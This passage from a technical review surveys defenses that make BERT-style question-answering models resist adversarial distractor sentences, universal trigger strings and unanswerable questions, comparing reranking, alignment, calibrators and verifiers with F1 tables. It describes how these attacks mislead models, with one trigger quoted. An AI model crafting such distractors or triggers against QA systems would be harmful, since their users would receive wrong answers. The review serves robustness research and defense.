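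Chen and colleagues found a similar conflict between the two faults when they tested RoBERTa on whether one sentence follows from another. Training on synonym swaps reduced the success rate of synonym attacks from 31% to 10% but raised that of antonym attacks from 56% to 67%. Training that also pushed antonym versions away from the original brought the rates to 28% for synonym attacks and 33% for antonym attacks.

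That method needs lists of synonyms and antonyms only during training, which makes the finished model simpler to run than Zhou and colleagues' system. But Chen and colleagues used the same kinds of swap for training and testing, so their results provide little evidence of how the model handles changes it hasn't seen.

### What each constraint added

To separate the effects of the constraints, Zhou and colleagues trained Mnemonic Reader on the mixture with each possible combination:

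| Constraints | Meaning-changing F1 | Meaning-preserving F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.0 | 63.6 |
| Entity | 70.5 | 66.3 |
| Lexical | 70.2 | 66.8 |
| Predicate | 66.3 | 63.3 |
| Entity and lexical | 71.8 | 69.2 |
| Entity and predicate | 71.6 | 66.5 |
| Lexical and predicate | 71.0 | 67.4 |
| All three | 72.4 | 69.7 |

The entity and lexical constraints seem to help with different items. On meaning-changing items, they add 1.5 and 1.2 points separately and 2.8 together.

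In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, the predicate constraint by itself lowered F1 by 2.7 points on meaning-changing items and by 0.3 on meaning-preserving ones, which contradicts their claim that any single constraint is better than none. Adding it to the other two constraints raised the scores by 0.6 and 0.5 points, differences small enough to be due to chance.

They suggest that verbs are harder to compare and that fewer of their items have a mismatched verb. Such mismatches are especially rare in AddSent, because its rules don't change the question's verb. In the Tesla example, the distractor repeats the question's "move", while the true sentence is about leaving. A constraint on verbs alone would tend to favor the distractor. The predicate constraint therefore has little chance to help on this test.

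### Failures of the language tools

Failures of the language tools or the knowledge bases account for 71 of the 100 errors that Zhou and colleagues examined by hand. Fixing these failures could improve results without a better base model, but the count doesn't show by how much. A more direct test would be to correct the extracted words and pairs by hand in those 71 cases, run the model again, and count how many answers become right. It would also help to know how often the tools fail on questions that the model answers correctly, since a failure that is equally common there may not be the cause of the errors.

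### Fewer abstentions or better choices

Zhou and colleagues excluded unanswerable questions from the scores because most of their models had learned to favor the "unanswerable" position. Including these questions would have rewarded models for abstaining too readily. But the scores therefore leave out one of the problems the constraints were meant to solve. In the paper's opening example, changing "America" to "Canada" makes the question unanswerable.

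Another difficulty with the exclusion is that, when every question has an answer, abstaining less often can raise a model's score. The constraints may make the model abstain less often even if they don't help it choose between sentences. For example, if "no answer" has a constraint score of 0, a sentence that scores +1 gains a factor of 2.72 over "no answer", whether it is the true answer sentence or a near miss that the constraints failed to catch.

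Tran and colleagues found that models trained on SQuAD 2.0 are more robust to distractors than their ordinary scores show. Removing the option to abstain revealed this robustness, without any comparison of names, antonyms or verbs.

Some of the gains from the constraints could likewise come from abstaining less. BERT's rise from 26.4 to 66.1 is the most likely example, because training only on meaning-changing items had probably taught it to abstain too often. Zhou and colleagues could have checked this by also forcing the unconstrained models to answer. If those models had then matched the constrained ones, the constraints would have helped mainly by reducing abstention. Scores on unanswerable questions would show whether the constraints also make a model answer when it should abstain.

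### SQuAD 2.0 questions the constraints could catch

Without those scores, the best available guide is the set of examples that Rajpurkar and colleagues give for each type of unanswerable question. Applying the published rules to them suggests the following:

| Question type | Relevant constraint | What would happen in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Entity swap | Entity | "Third" and "fourth" assessment report would count as different if the program gave both words the same type and found enough shared context. |
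| Antonym | Lexical | "Decline" is a noun and "spread" is a verb, so the program would not compare them. |
| Other neutral | Predicate | The verb network would have to separate "discovered" from "concluded" and "caused". |
| Negation | None | "Never" has no opposite in the passage to pair with. |
| Mutual exclusion | None | "Unconditionally" has no opposite in the passage either. |
| Impossible condition | None | "Union", "Jacksonville" and "leave" all match, which would favor the near miss. |

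The antonym example shows that a constraint can fail even on the type of question it was designed for. In the passage, the extinction of the dinosaurs let the rainforest spread, but the question asks what led to the rainforest's decline. The verb network might still detect a difference between "led" and "allowed … spread".

In the *Y. pestis* example, the entity constraint could work against the predicate constraint. The question and the passage name the same bacterium, so the entity score would favor the near miss. The verb network's penalty would have to be large enough to outweigh the entity score and rank "no answer" above every span.

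If each constraint caught every question of its type, the three together would cover only 65 of the 100 questions that Rajpurkar and colleagues sampled. The real number would be lower, because the rules miss the sample's antonym example. The predicate constraint would have the largest group, 24 questions, but it contributed least in Zhou and colleagues' test.

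## Constraints applied when the answer is chosen

Zhou and colleagues trained their soft constraints on a mixture that included distractors. Two other methods train only on ordinary SQuAD questions and compare the question with the passage when the system chooses its answer. One ranks an answer higher if its sentence shares names with the question. The other matches each part of the question to a part of the passage. Both made BERT more resistant to distractors but lowered its score on ordinary questions.

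### Reranking by shared names

Majumder and colleagues leave the trained model unchanged and only reorder its answers, so their method works with any model that gives probabilities to spans. It has four steps:

1. Take the model's ten most probable spans. If a span crosses a sentence boundary, split it there.
2. Run a separate program that finds the names in the question and in each answer sentence.
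3. Count how many words from the question's names also occur in the names in each answer sentence.
4. Put the answers with the highest count first. Answers with the same count keep the model's order.

In the Super Bowl example, the question is "What is the name of the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII?" Its one name supplies three words: "Super", "Bowl" and "XXXIII". The table assumes that the program finds every name, and the probabilities are invented:

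| Answer | Names in its sentence | Shared words | Model's probability | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeff Dean | Jeff Dean, Champ Bowl XXXIV | 1 | 0.60 | 3 |
| John Elway | John Elway, Broncos, Super Bowl XXXIII, Denver | 3 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Peyton Manning | Peyton Manning, Super Bowls | 1 | 0.10 | 4 |
| 39 | Super Bowl | 2 | 0.05 | 2 |

"John Elway" moves to first place. The probabilities matter only for ties, so "John Elway" would win even with a probability of 0.01, as long as it was among the ten best spans. A soft constraint usually can't correct a mistake when the model gives the wrong answer a very high probability. But for the same reason, reranking can replace a right answer with a probability close to 1.

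Majumder and colleagues compared this with two more complicated defenses that also train only on ordinary SQuAD. QAInfomax gives BERT an extra training objective, which strengthens the statistical link between its vectors for the answer and the question. The Syntactic Leveraging Network adds a component to BiDAF that encodes who did what in the question and the passage. The F1 scores, which for AddSent and AddOneSent cover only items with a distractor, were:

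| Model | Ordinary | AddSent | AddOneSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 89.4 | 40.9 | 54.6 |
| BERT with QAInfomax | 87.7 | 41.8 | 55.5 |
| BERT with reranking | 80.2 | 61.2 | 71.3 |
| BiDAF | 72.4 | 21.4 | – |
| BiDAF with Syntactic Leveraging Network | 72.3 | 22.8 | – |
| BiDAF with reranking | 72.3 | 45.4 | 46.1 |

Reranking raised BERT's AddSent score by 20.3 points, while QAInfomax raised it by 0.9. However, reranking also lowered BERT's score on ordinary questions by 9.2 points. BiDAF's score on ordinary questions barely fell. Majumder and colleagues suggest that BiDAF already relies more on matching words, so the reranker picks the same answer more often.

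### Where reranking fails

The simplest failure occurs when the sentence containing the answer doesn't repeat the names in the question. For example, the answer to a question about how long the fighting lasted in the Seven Years' War is "six years". This answer appears in a sentence that describes the fighting in North America but doesn't name the war. The reranker ranks another sentence, which does name the war, higher.

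Like the soft constraints, reranking can't help the model choose between spans in the same sentence. When asked how a 1979 attempt to establish a Scottish Assembly went, the system answered with the name of the referendum instead of "failed". When asked about the United Methodist Church's membership in the United States, it confused the US figure of 7.9 million with the total of 11.4 million.

Some distractors also pass the test. A distractor that keeps all of the question's names and changes only an adjective can tie with the true sentence, and the answer is then whichever one the model originally preferred. Changed dates can cause ties too, because the name-finding program was trained on CoNLL-2003, a dataset that labels people, places, organizations and other names, but not dates.

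### What a simple rule implies about AddSent

Majumder and colleagues use reranking mainly to criticize AddSent rather than to defend against it. They argue that if counting shared names beats more complex methods by such a margin, AddSent is a weak test of reading, because a complex method that does well on it may only have learned to compare names.

The high share of changed names among the misleading sentences that Jia and Liang examined, three-quarters, supports this argument.

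The rule helped less against a second attack, universal triggers, which are short, mostly meaningless strings that an attacker can add to any passage to get a model to give a chosen answer. The trigger for "why" questions, for example, ends in "to kill american people". With triggers in the passage, reranking raised BiDAF's F1 by 1.9 points on "who" questions, 1.7 on "when" questions and 5.3 on "where" questions, and lowered it by 0.3 on "why" questions. BiDAF also had less room to improve, since it scored 74.4 on "who" questions with the trigger but 21.4 on AddSent.

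In their comparison with other defenses, Majumder and colleagues deliberately excluded methods that train on distractors, including Zhou and colleagues' constraints. Their results therefore don't show that name counting would match those methods.

### Matching the question part by part

Counting names ignores how the words in a sentence are related. Jifan Chen and Greg Durrett include those relations in *Robust Question Answering Through Sub-part Alignment*. They reason that an answer is probably right if every part of the question has a good counterpart in the passage.

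The system first divides the question and the passage into predicates and arguments. An argument is a phrase that identifies who or what took part in an event, or when or where it happened. In a question about what day Super Bowl 50 was played, the predicate is "played" and the arguments are "what day" and "Super Bowl 50".

These parts become the nodes of a graph, and links connect each predicate to its arguments. A second program links phrases that refer to the same thing, even in different sentences. In the Super Bowl passage, one sentence introduces "Super Bowl 50" and a later one gives the date of "the game" as February 7, 2016. Linking "the game" to "Super Bowl 50" connects the date to the event.

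The system then aligns each question node with one passage node. BERT reads the question and passage together and produces a vector for every node. The score of an alignment is

f(a) = Σᵢ S(qᵢ, c_aᵢ), where S(q, c) = q · c

Here qᵢ is the vector of question node i, and c_aᵢ is the vector of the passage node aligned with it. Each pair's score is the dot product of its two vectors, and the alignment's score is the sum of the pair scores.

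The question phrase, such as "what day", should align with a node that contains the answer. The system passes the sentence containing that node to an ordinary BERT question answering model, which selects the exact span. Using the node alone lowered F1 from 50.5 to 46.7 on AddSent, partly because some nodes contain only part of the answer.

### The distance limit

For the Super Bowl question, the distractor is about a "Champ Bowl" on August 18, 1991. Suppose it repeats the verb "played" and the model gives these invented scores:

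| Question node | Match in the original passage | Score | Match in the distractor | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| what day | on February 7, 2016 | 4 | August 18, 1991 | 5 |
| played | played | 5 | played | 6 |
| Super Bowl 50 | Super Bowl 50 | 6 | Champ Bowl | 1 |
| **Total** | | **15** | | **12** |

The distractor matches "what day" better, so a system that used only that node would choose the wrong date. But "Super Bowl 50" matches the distractor's "Champ Bowl" poorly, so the original passage has the higher total score.

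This works only if the system can't choose each node's best match from anywhere in the passage. Otherwise it could combine the distractor's date and verb with the original "Super Bowl 50", for a total of 17, and return the wrong date. Chen and Durrett prevent this by requiring the matches for neighboring question nodes to be at most three links apart in the passage. "Super Bowl 50" is two links from the original "played", by way of "the game". The distractor has no link to "Super Bowl 50" unless the program wrongly treats the Champ Bowl as the same event.

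Checking every alignment would take too long. With six question nodes and 60 passage nodes, there are 60⁶, or about 47 billion, before applying the limit. The system therefore uses beam search, which keeps only the most promising partial alignments:

1. Start with the 20 highest-scoring pairs of nodes.
2. For each partial alignment, find the passage nodes that the distance limit still allows.
3. Add each possible new pair, update the totals and keep the best 20.
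4. Repeat until every question node has a match.

The search can miss the best alignment if one of its early steps scores poorly.

### Training without labeled alignments

SQuAD labels the right answer but not which parts of the question and passage correspond. Chen and Durrett create these alignment labels automatically. They match the question phrase to the node containing the answer, then choose the other pairs by how many words the two nodes share. If a question node shares no words with the passage, they use the match that the current model scores highest during training.

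BERT first learns to match each node separately. It then trains on whole alignments, with the loss

max(0, max over a of [f(a) + H(a, a\*)] − f(a\*))

where a\* is the labeled alignment and H(a, a\*) is the number of nodes that alignment a matches differently. The loss is zero only if the labeled alignment beats every other by at least one point per difference. In the example, the wrong alignment differs on all three nodes and scores 12, so the loss is 12 + 3 − 15 = 0. If it scored 14, the loss would be 2.

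### Results for alignment

Chen and Durrett also tested a version without the training and search over whole alignments. The F1 scores below are for questions that contain a question word and that the language tools could analyze. The AddSent and AddOneSent scores cover only items with a distractor:

| Test | BERT | Nodes matched separately | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SQuAD | 87.8 | 85.2 | 84.5 |
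| AddSent | 39.2 | 46.8 | 50.5 |
| AddOneSent | 52.6 | 59.6 | 62.8 |
| Natural Questions | 59.4 | 62.3 | 61.5 |
| NewsQA | 48.5 | 47.1 | 48.1 |
| BioASQ | 52.4 | 52.1 | 53.4 |
| TextbookQA | 25.3 | 34.6 | 38.4 |

On AddSent, the full method gained 11.3 points over BERT, but 7.6 of them came from matching the nodes separately. So training BERT to account for every part of the question seems to have helped more than searching for a consistent alignment.

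The last four tests use search queries, news articles, biomedical texts and school textbooks, with no added distractors. The full method beat BERT on three of the four, by 13.1 points on TextbookQA and by 1.0 and 2.1 on the other two. This is some evidence that alignment does more than detect AddSent's sentences, although most of the gain was on TextbookQA.

It also made the model less vulnerable to universal triggers, which lowered BERT's F1 by 8.3 to 16.8 points, depending on the type of question, but the alignment model's by only 2.0 to 5.6. Majumder and colleagues found that the triggers didn't lower their BERT model's score, so the size of this benefit may depend on the setup.

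When a question lacks a question word or the tools can't analyze it, the system uses ordinary BERT. Over all questions, the system scored 84.7 on ordinary SQuAD, 47.1 on AddSent and 60.1 on AddOneSent. The paper gives the same three BERT scores for all questions as for the selected questions, so at least one of the comparisons may not use exactly the same questions for both systems. The 7.9-point gain on AddSent over all questions is the safer estimate.

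### Requiring the names to match

Because the alignment is explicit, the model can be barred from making particular matches. Chen and Durrett noticed that when the model chose a distractor, it had usually matched a name in the question to a different name. They added a hard constraint that an argument containing names can match only a passage node with exactly the same names, so "Super Bowl 50" cannot match "Champ Bowl". If no permitted alignment exists, the model leaves the question unanswered.

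This raised F1 to 71.4 on the 60% of questions the system still answered. Chen and Durrett report a gain of 8.6 points, so the starting score was 62.8, which is the model's score on AddOneSent, not on the harder AddSent.

The constraint also rejects many questions that the model would have answered correctly. If it left the remaining answers unchanged, the rejected 40% would have had an average F1 of

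(62.8 − 0.60 × 71.4) / 0.40 ≈ 50

About half of the answers the constraint discards are therefore correct. That share would be higher if the constraint also corrected some of the answers it let through.

Hard constraints reject some right answers because they require exact matches. In the example about America's largest city in the 1780s, the constraint would reject the right answer because its sentence says "U.S." instead of "America". Chen and Durrett found another cause in their model's errors. Sometimes the passage had the right name, but no path in the graph connected it to the answer, because the graph links sentences only through phrases that refer to the same thing.

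### The worst-aligned pair

Chen and Durrett's softer rule rejects an answer if any one pair in its alignment is much worse than a good match. It has three steps:

1. Find S_max, the highest score of any possible pair for this question and passage.
2. For each pair in the chosen alignment, subtract its score from S_max.
3. Take the largest difference, called the worst alignment gap, and reject the answer if it exceeds a threshold.

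The printed formula takes the smallest difference, but this is probably a mistake, since the rule is meant to find bad pairs. Measuring from S_max is necessary because typical scores vary between questions.

In the Super Bowl example, S_max is 6. The correct alignment has scores of 4, 5 and 6, so its worst gap is 2. The distractor's alignment has scores of 5, 6 and 1, so its worst gap is 5. A threshold of 3 would accept the correct alignment and reject the distractor's.

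Using the worst gap avoids the problem in the Tesla example, where several good matches made up for a bad one in the sum. It also works on questions without names, and each rejection can be traced to the pair that failed.

When Chen and Durrett set the threshold so that the system answered as many questions as under the hard constraint, the softer rule gave a higher F1. However, the softer rule depends on the model giving wrong matches low scores. With the similarities in the Tesla example, it would rate the distractor as more reliable than the true sentence. The distractor's worst match, "Tadakatsu" for "Tesla", has a gap of 0.40, while the true sentence's worst matches have gaps of 0.50 because it expresses "city" and "move" in other words.

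### BERT's misplaced confidence

An ordinary model could also use its own probabilities to withhold its least certain answers. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) study this approach in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*. Unlike in SQuAD 2.0, the aim is to decline questions that the model would get wrong, even if the passage answers them. With a useful measure of confidence, accuracy should rise as coverage (the share of questions the system answers) falls.

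Chen and Durrett ranked BERT's answers to distractor items by probability and found that the most confident ones were very inaccurate. They suggest that BERT learned to rely on words shared with the question, so its confidence is highest when a distractor closely resembles the question. If so, raising the confidence threshold removes correct answers and keeps those taken from distractors.

RoBERTa's probabilities were only slightly more useful. Ye and Durrett (2021), in *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?*, tested a model that scored 92.2 F1 on ordinary SQuAD and 68.0 on AddSent items. They also trained a calibrator, a separate program that predicts whether each answer is right. It estimates how much each word contributed to the answer by hiding words and running the model again, then adds up these contributions by part of speech. An answer that depends little on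 the proper nouns in the question is more likely to be wrong. The F1 scores were:

| Coverage | Ranked by RoBERTa's probability | Ranked by the calibrator |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 72.4 | 92.3 |
| 50% | 72.1 | 84.2 |
| 75% | 70.4 | 75.9 |
| 100% | 68.0 | 68.0 |

RoBERTa's score rose by only 4.4 points when it used its own probabilities to decline three-quarters of the questions. With the calibrator, the quarter of answers ranked highest was about as accurate as RoBERTa's answers to ordinary questions.

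The calibrator was trained on 500 distractor items, though, while Chen and Durrett's rules needed none. Training RoBERTa itself on 500 such items raised its F1 to 84.3 with every question answered, which matches the calibrator's F1 with only half the questions answered. A calibrator is therefore most useful when the user can't retrain the model.

Calibrators also transferred poorly. When trained on trivia questions or on questions that combine several facts, they ranked the answers to distractor items slightly worse than RoBERTa's own probabilities did. They helped when the test mixed distractor items with ordinary SQuAD questions, perhaps because separating the two groups is easier than finding the errors within one.

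Models can be overconfident on unfamiliar datasets as well as on distractors. Kamath and colleagues trained BERT on SQuAD and tested it on five other datasets. When BERT gave an answer a probability of 0.6, the answer was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD but only 45% of the time on the others. On an equal mixture of familiar and unfamiliar questions, BERT could answer 48% at 80% accuracy. A calibrator that used the passage length, the answer length and BERT's five highest probabilities raised the share answered to 56%. The best possible share was 75%.

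Neither BERT's probabilities nor the calibrator helped much on SQuAD 2.0. When Kamath and colleagues treated low-confidence questions as unanswerable, the exact match score was 53.1 using BERT's probabilities and 54.0 using the calibrator, compared with 48.9 for always giving the more common response.

### Unreliable matches between verbs

Chen and Durrett examined the scores of individual pairs and found that the model matched noun phrases well but predicates badly. It gave very high scores to predicates that shared words with the question, even in a distractor. In one example, the model confidently matched the verbs, which left only "Jeff Dean" in the distractor to pair with "Luther's 95 Theses", and the low score of that second pair revealed the error.

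They conclude that training on SQuAD 1.1 doesn't teach a model to compare predicates, and suggest training this skill on other data or building a separate component for it.

AddSent rarely exposes this weakness because its rules leave verbs unchanged. If a near miss has the right names but the wrong verb, as in the *Y. pestis* example, the name counter rewards it and the hard constraint permits it. The worst alignment gap could catch it only if the model gave the match between the two verbs a low score. Chen and Durrett note that many SQuAD 2.0 questions also depend on how the arguments relate to each other, which their method doesn't model.

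### The price of each method

The changes in F1 from each study's own BERT model were:

| Method | Ordinary questions | AddSent | AddOneSent | Questions left unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reranking by names | −9.2 | +20.3 | +16.7 | None |
| Alignment, selected questions | −3.3 | +11.3 | +10.2 | None |
| Alignment, all questions | −3.1 | +7.9 | +7.5 | None |
| Alignment with exact names | – | – | +18.8 | 40% |

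Whether reranking or alignment is worthwhile depends on how often distractors occur. If a share p of passages contains an AddSent distractor, reranking changes the average F1 by

20.3p − 9.2(1 − p)

This is positive only if p is above 31%. For alignment, the same calculation gives a threshold of 23% on the selected questions and 28% on all of them. Few ordinary collections of text would contain so many sentences written to mislead a model. Near misses that occur naturally don't change this conclusion much, because the ordinary SQuAD score already includes them.

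On AddOneSent, reranking scored 71.3 with every question answered, while the exact-name constraint scored 71.4 on the 60% of questions it answered. The two studies used different selections of questions, but the similar scores suggest that choosing another candidate answer can be better than giving none when the passage contains the right one.

If F1 is treated as the share of right answers, the alignment model gets about 63 of every 100 AddOneSent questions right and 37 wrong. With the exact-name constraint, it gets 43 right and 17 wrong, and leaves 40 unanswered. The constraint therefore loses about one right answer for each wrong one it avoids, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good.

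## Logic rules on attention, consistency losses and answer verifiers

Reranking and alignment choose among answers by comparing the question with the passage. Researchers have also built logical rules into a network's attention scores, its training loss, and a separate check on the answer it extracts. Only the separate check directly tests whether the passage supports that answer.

### Rules on attention scores

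BiDAF uses attention to compare the passage with the question. For each passage word, it scores every question word, and softmax turns the scores into weights. Later layers receive the weighted average of the question words' vectors.

Li and Srikumar (2019), in *Augmenting Neural Networks with First-order Logic*, adjust these scores with logical rules. Their simple rule covers every content word i of the passage and j of the question:

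K(i, j) → A′(i, j)

K(i, j) is true if ConceptNet links the two words, and A′(i, j) is true if the network aligns them. The rule therefore says that related words should align. A cautious version applies only if the network already tends to align the pair, which A(i, j) represents:

K(i, j) ∧ A(i, j) → A′(i, j)

A network can't learn from values that jump between true and false, so Li and Srikumar use numbers from 0 to 1. If n statements have truth values z₁ to zₙ, the statement that all of them hold has the value

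d = max(0, z₁ + … + zₙ − n + 1)

The network then adds ρd to the attention score, where ρ sets the strength of the rule. An infinite ρ would make the rule a hard constraint, but Li and Srikumar use ρ = 2. The simple rule therefore adds 2 to the score of every linked pair, while the cautious rule adds 2a, where a is the pair's original attention weight.

One of their passages calls Julius Caesar a "notable author of Latin prose", and the question is "Which Roman general is known for writing prose?" Suppose ConceptNet links "author" only to "writing". With invented scores for three of the question's words, the attention weights for "author" are:

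| Question word | Original score | Original weight | Simple rule | Cautious rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| general | 1.5 | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| writing | 1.0 | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.40 |
| prose | 1.0 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.23 |

The rules add no learned parameters, and the rest of the network trains as usual.

### Why the gain shrinks with more data

Li and Srikumar trained BiDAF on different shares of SQuAD 1.1, with and without ELMo's pretrained vectors. The F1 scores, averaged over three runs, were:

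| Model | 10% of the data | 20% of the data | All the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 57.5 | 65.7 | 75.7 |
| BiDAF with simple rule | 61.5 | 67.2 | 77.4 |
| BiDAF with cautious rule | 60.7 | 66.6 | 77.0 |
| BiDAF with ELMo | 71.8 | 76.9 | 83.9 |
| BiDAF with ELMo and simple rule | 73.0 | 77.7 | 84.1 |

The simple rule added 4.0 points with a tenth of the training data but only 1.7 with all of it. Li and Srikumar explain that a network with more examples depends less on outside information. It can learn from the examples that "author" and "writing" go together.

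The results with ELMo support this explanation. ELMo has already learned about related words from a large amount of text, and when the model used its vectors, the rule added only 1.2 points with 10% of the data and 0.2 with all of it. A similar rule also helped less with more data on SNLI, a set of about 550,000 sentence pairs labeled for whether one follows from the other. With 1% of the data, the rule raised accuracy from 61.2% to 64.9%, but with all of it, accuracy fell from 87.1% to 86.9%.

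None of these tests included distractors, and the rule isn't designed to reject them. Attention affects which words the network compares, not whether it treats them as equivalent. The rule also aligns words joined by ConceptNet's DistinctFrom link, such as "August" and "September". Aligning these words could help a network detect a wrong date, but only if it has learned in training that the difference matters. Li and Srikumar note that the simple rule is essentially the same as giving the network a fixed feature for related words. Wang and Bansal's synonym and antonym marks, which were also features of this kind, raised the AddSent score by only about two points.

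Another of Li and Srikumar's rules is better suited to catching near misses. Their rule for SNLI is that if a content word in the second sentence has no counterpart in the first, the second sentence doesn't follow. A similar rule for question answering might catch the word "unconditionally" in the SQuAD 2.0 question about BSkyB, because the passage has no counterpart for it. However, they found many sentence pairs that break the SNLI rule. The rule raised accuracy from 61.2% to 62.5% with 1% of the data and made no real difference with all of it.

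The order of the network's calculations also limits the possible rules, because a rule can only use earlier values to change later ones. "If the answer is in this sentence, the names match" wouldn't work because it starts from the answer, which the network computes last, but the equivalent "If the names don't match, the answer isn't in this sentence" would.

### Penalizing contradictory answers

*Logic-Guided Data Augmentation and Regularization for Consistent Question Answering* (Asai and Hajishirzi, 2020) compares a model's answers to related questions. In one passage about two magazines, Golf Magazine and El Nuevo Cojo, Time Inc. owns the first. If the answer to "Which one is owned by Time Inc?" is Golf Magazine, the answer to "Which one is not owned by Time Inc?" must be El Nuevo Cojo.

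A program writes the second question by adding or removing "not", or by replacing a word with its opposite from a list of 64 pairs that annotators compiled. The other candidate becomes the right answer. The consistency loss for the pair is

loss = |log p(right answer to question 1) − log p(right answer to question 2)|

If the model gives the two right answers probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the loss is log 4, or 1.39. Asai and Hajishirzi add this loss only after a few rounds of ordinary training, because the model's early predictions are too unreliable to compare.

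They use a second loss for chains of causes. If a tsunami makes wood moister, and moister wood weathers more, then a tsunami leads to more weathering. With p₁ and p₂ for the two links and p₃ for the conclusion, the loss is

loss = |log p₁ + log p₂ − log p₃|

If p₁ is 0.9 and p₂ is 0.8, the loss is zero when p₃ is 0.72.

They tested RoBERTa on three datasets. WIQA asks about causes and effects, QuaRel has multiple-choice questions about everyday physical comparisons, and HotpotQA's comparison questions require the model to extract a span:

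| Dataset | Measure | RoBERTa | Added questions | Added questions and loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WIQA | Accuracy | 77.5% | 78.3% | 78.5% |
| WIQA | Inconsistent answers | 12.0% | 6.0% | 5.8% |
| QuaRel | Accuracy | 80.0% | 84.7% | 85.0% |
| QuaRel | Inconsistent answers | 19.2% | 13.3% | 10.3% |
| HotpotQA | F1 | 75.5 | 78.0 | 76.9 |
| HotpotQA | Inconsistent answers | 65.2% | 6.3% | 7.2% |

Most of the improvement came from training on the added questions. On HotpotQA, the only extractive dataset of the three, the consistency loss lowered F1 by 1.1 points and made the answers slightly less consistent.

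Ordinary RoBERTa's 65.2% shows that it often ignored negation. It chose rhodotypos both when asked whether corokia or rhodotypos is native to Asia and when asked which of the two is not. The drop to 6.3% is harder to interpret, because a model could achieve it by switching to the other name whenever the question contains "not", and the test pairs appear to follow the same patterns as the added training questions.

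The consistency loss measures whether the answers agree with each other, not whether the passage supports them. A model that swapped the two magazines would get both questions wrong, but its answers would be consistent. If it gave each right answer a probability of 0.1, the consistency loss would be zero, and only the ordinary loss would penalize the errors.

The method also needs a second question with a known answer. Reversing a question that compares two magazines provides one, but changing "America" to "Canada" in the question about the largest city leaves no answer in the passage, and Asai and Hajishirzi's models cannot abstain.

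### Keeping context vectors stable

A different loss compares a model's internal vectors instead of its answers. Xu, Zou and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Lexical Embeddings for Robust Question Answering*, randomly choose some input words and replace each one's vector with the average of its nearest neighbors' vectors. Averaging about four neighbors worked best. BERT processes both versions of the text, and the context-constraint loss is the squared distance between its contextual vectors for the original, C, and for the altered version, C′:

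loss = (1/k) Σ ‖C_l − C′_l‖²

The sum covers k randomly chosen layers l. Training adds a weighted version of this loss to the ordinary one.

This raised BERT-base from 52.9 to 57.0 F1 on AddSent and from 87.3 to 88.5 on ordinary questions. Each gain closed about 9% of the gap to a perfect score, so better general performance could explain the gain on distractors. BERT-large improved less on AddSent, from 67.8 to 69.8, and fell from 93.3 to 91.8 on ordinary questions. With BERT-base, the altered words alone added 0.1 points on AddSent and the loss alone added 1.5, compared with 4.1 for both together.

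Any gain on distractors is somewhat surprising, because the loss trains BERT to ignore small changes in its input, much as Yang and colleagues' method does. Xu and colleagues argue that BERT learns to depend less on the word itself and more on its context, but a distractor often has the right context and the wrong word. Asai and Hajishirzi instead add questions that train a model to change its answer when a small edit reverses the meaning.

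### A second model that checks the answer

Hu, Wei and colleagues (2018), in *Read + Verify*, add a check after extraction:

1. A reader, based on Mnemonic Reader, chooses a candidate answer and estimates the probability that the question has no answer.
2. A verifier receives the question, the candidate and the answer sentence, and makes its own estimate.
3. The system averages the two probabilities and abstains if the result exceeds a threshold.

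If the reader's estimate is 0.3 and the verifier's is 0.9, the average is 0.6, and a threshold of 0.5 makes the system abstain.

The reader must propose a candidate even when the question has no answer, so Hu and colleagues train it on these questions to find the plausible answers that SQuAD 2.0's crowdworkers highlighted. They train the verifier only on the sentences that contain right or plausible answers, because the conflict between question and passage usually involves only a few words, such as "decline" in the question and "spread out" in the passage. Their best verifier combines an early GPT language model with a network that compares the question and the sentence word by word.

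The verifier improved all four readers on the SQuAD 2.0 development set:

| Reader | F1 alone | F1 with verifier | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DocQA | 64.8 | 69.2 | 4.4 |
| DocQA with ELMo | 67.6 | 70.7 | 3.1 |
| Mnemonic Reader | 69.1 | 71.5 | 2.4 |
| Mnemonic Reader with ELMo | 73.7 | 74.8 | 1.1 |

The best system scored 74.2 on the test set. As with the attention rules, better models gained less.

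The verifier mainly restored right answers rather than rejecting wrong ones. With Mnemonic Reader, the share of questions wrongly left unanswered fell from 17.0% to 11.3%, while the share answered despite having no answer rose from 10.2% to 11.8%. This balance depends partly on the threshold, which Hu and colleagues set to maximize F1.

They also sorted 50 unanswerable questions that their best system had wrongly answered, using the categories from Rajpurkar and colleagues' sample:

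| Type | Share of the system's errors | Share of unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Other neutral | 32% | 24% |
| Entity swap | 24% | 21% |
| Mutual exclusion | 16% | 15% |
| Impossible condition | 14% | 4% |
| Antonym | 8% | 20% |
| Answerable | 6% | 7% |
| Negation | 0% | 9% |

The system rarely failed on negation and antonyms, which a single word often reveals. It did worse when the question added a condition or asked for something the passage didn't state. The samples are small, though, and without the same count for the reader alone, it isn't clear how much the verifier contributed.

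Later reading models left less room for improvement. *Retrospective Reader for Machine Reading Comprehension* (Zhang, Yang and Zhao, 2020) combines a model that extracts an answer with a second model that judges only whether the question is answerable. This raised F1 on the development set from 90.2 to 90.9 with the language model ALBERT and from 90.6 to 91.3 with ELECTRA. Combining two ordinary ALBERT models gave 90.6, so more than half of ALBERT's 0.7-point gain may come from just having a second model.

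One of their examples is a near miss that comparing names could not catch. According to the passage, Southern California is the third most populated megalopolis in the United States, after the Great Lakes and the Northeast. The question asks for the second and third most populated "after Southern California". ALBERT returned the Great Lakes and the Northeast, while the combined system correctly abstained. However, the second model does not receive the candidate answer, so it checks only the question.

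### Turning the answer into a statement

An entailment model decides whether one text follows from another, which is close to what a verifier has to do. Chen, Choi and Durrett (2021), in *Can NLI Models Verify QA Systems' Predictions?*, convert question answering into this task in four steps:

1. A question answering model proposes an answer.
2. A language model turns the question and answer into a statement.
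3. Another language model rewrites the answer sentence so that it makes sense alone, for example by replacing "the series" with the series' name.
4. An entailment model decides whether the statement follows from the rewritten sentence.

The rewriting step addresses the problem that pronouns caused for Zhou and colleagues' entity constraint. It would turn "She opened the museum in 1998" into a sentence about Ann Lee that a program can compare with the question.

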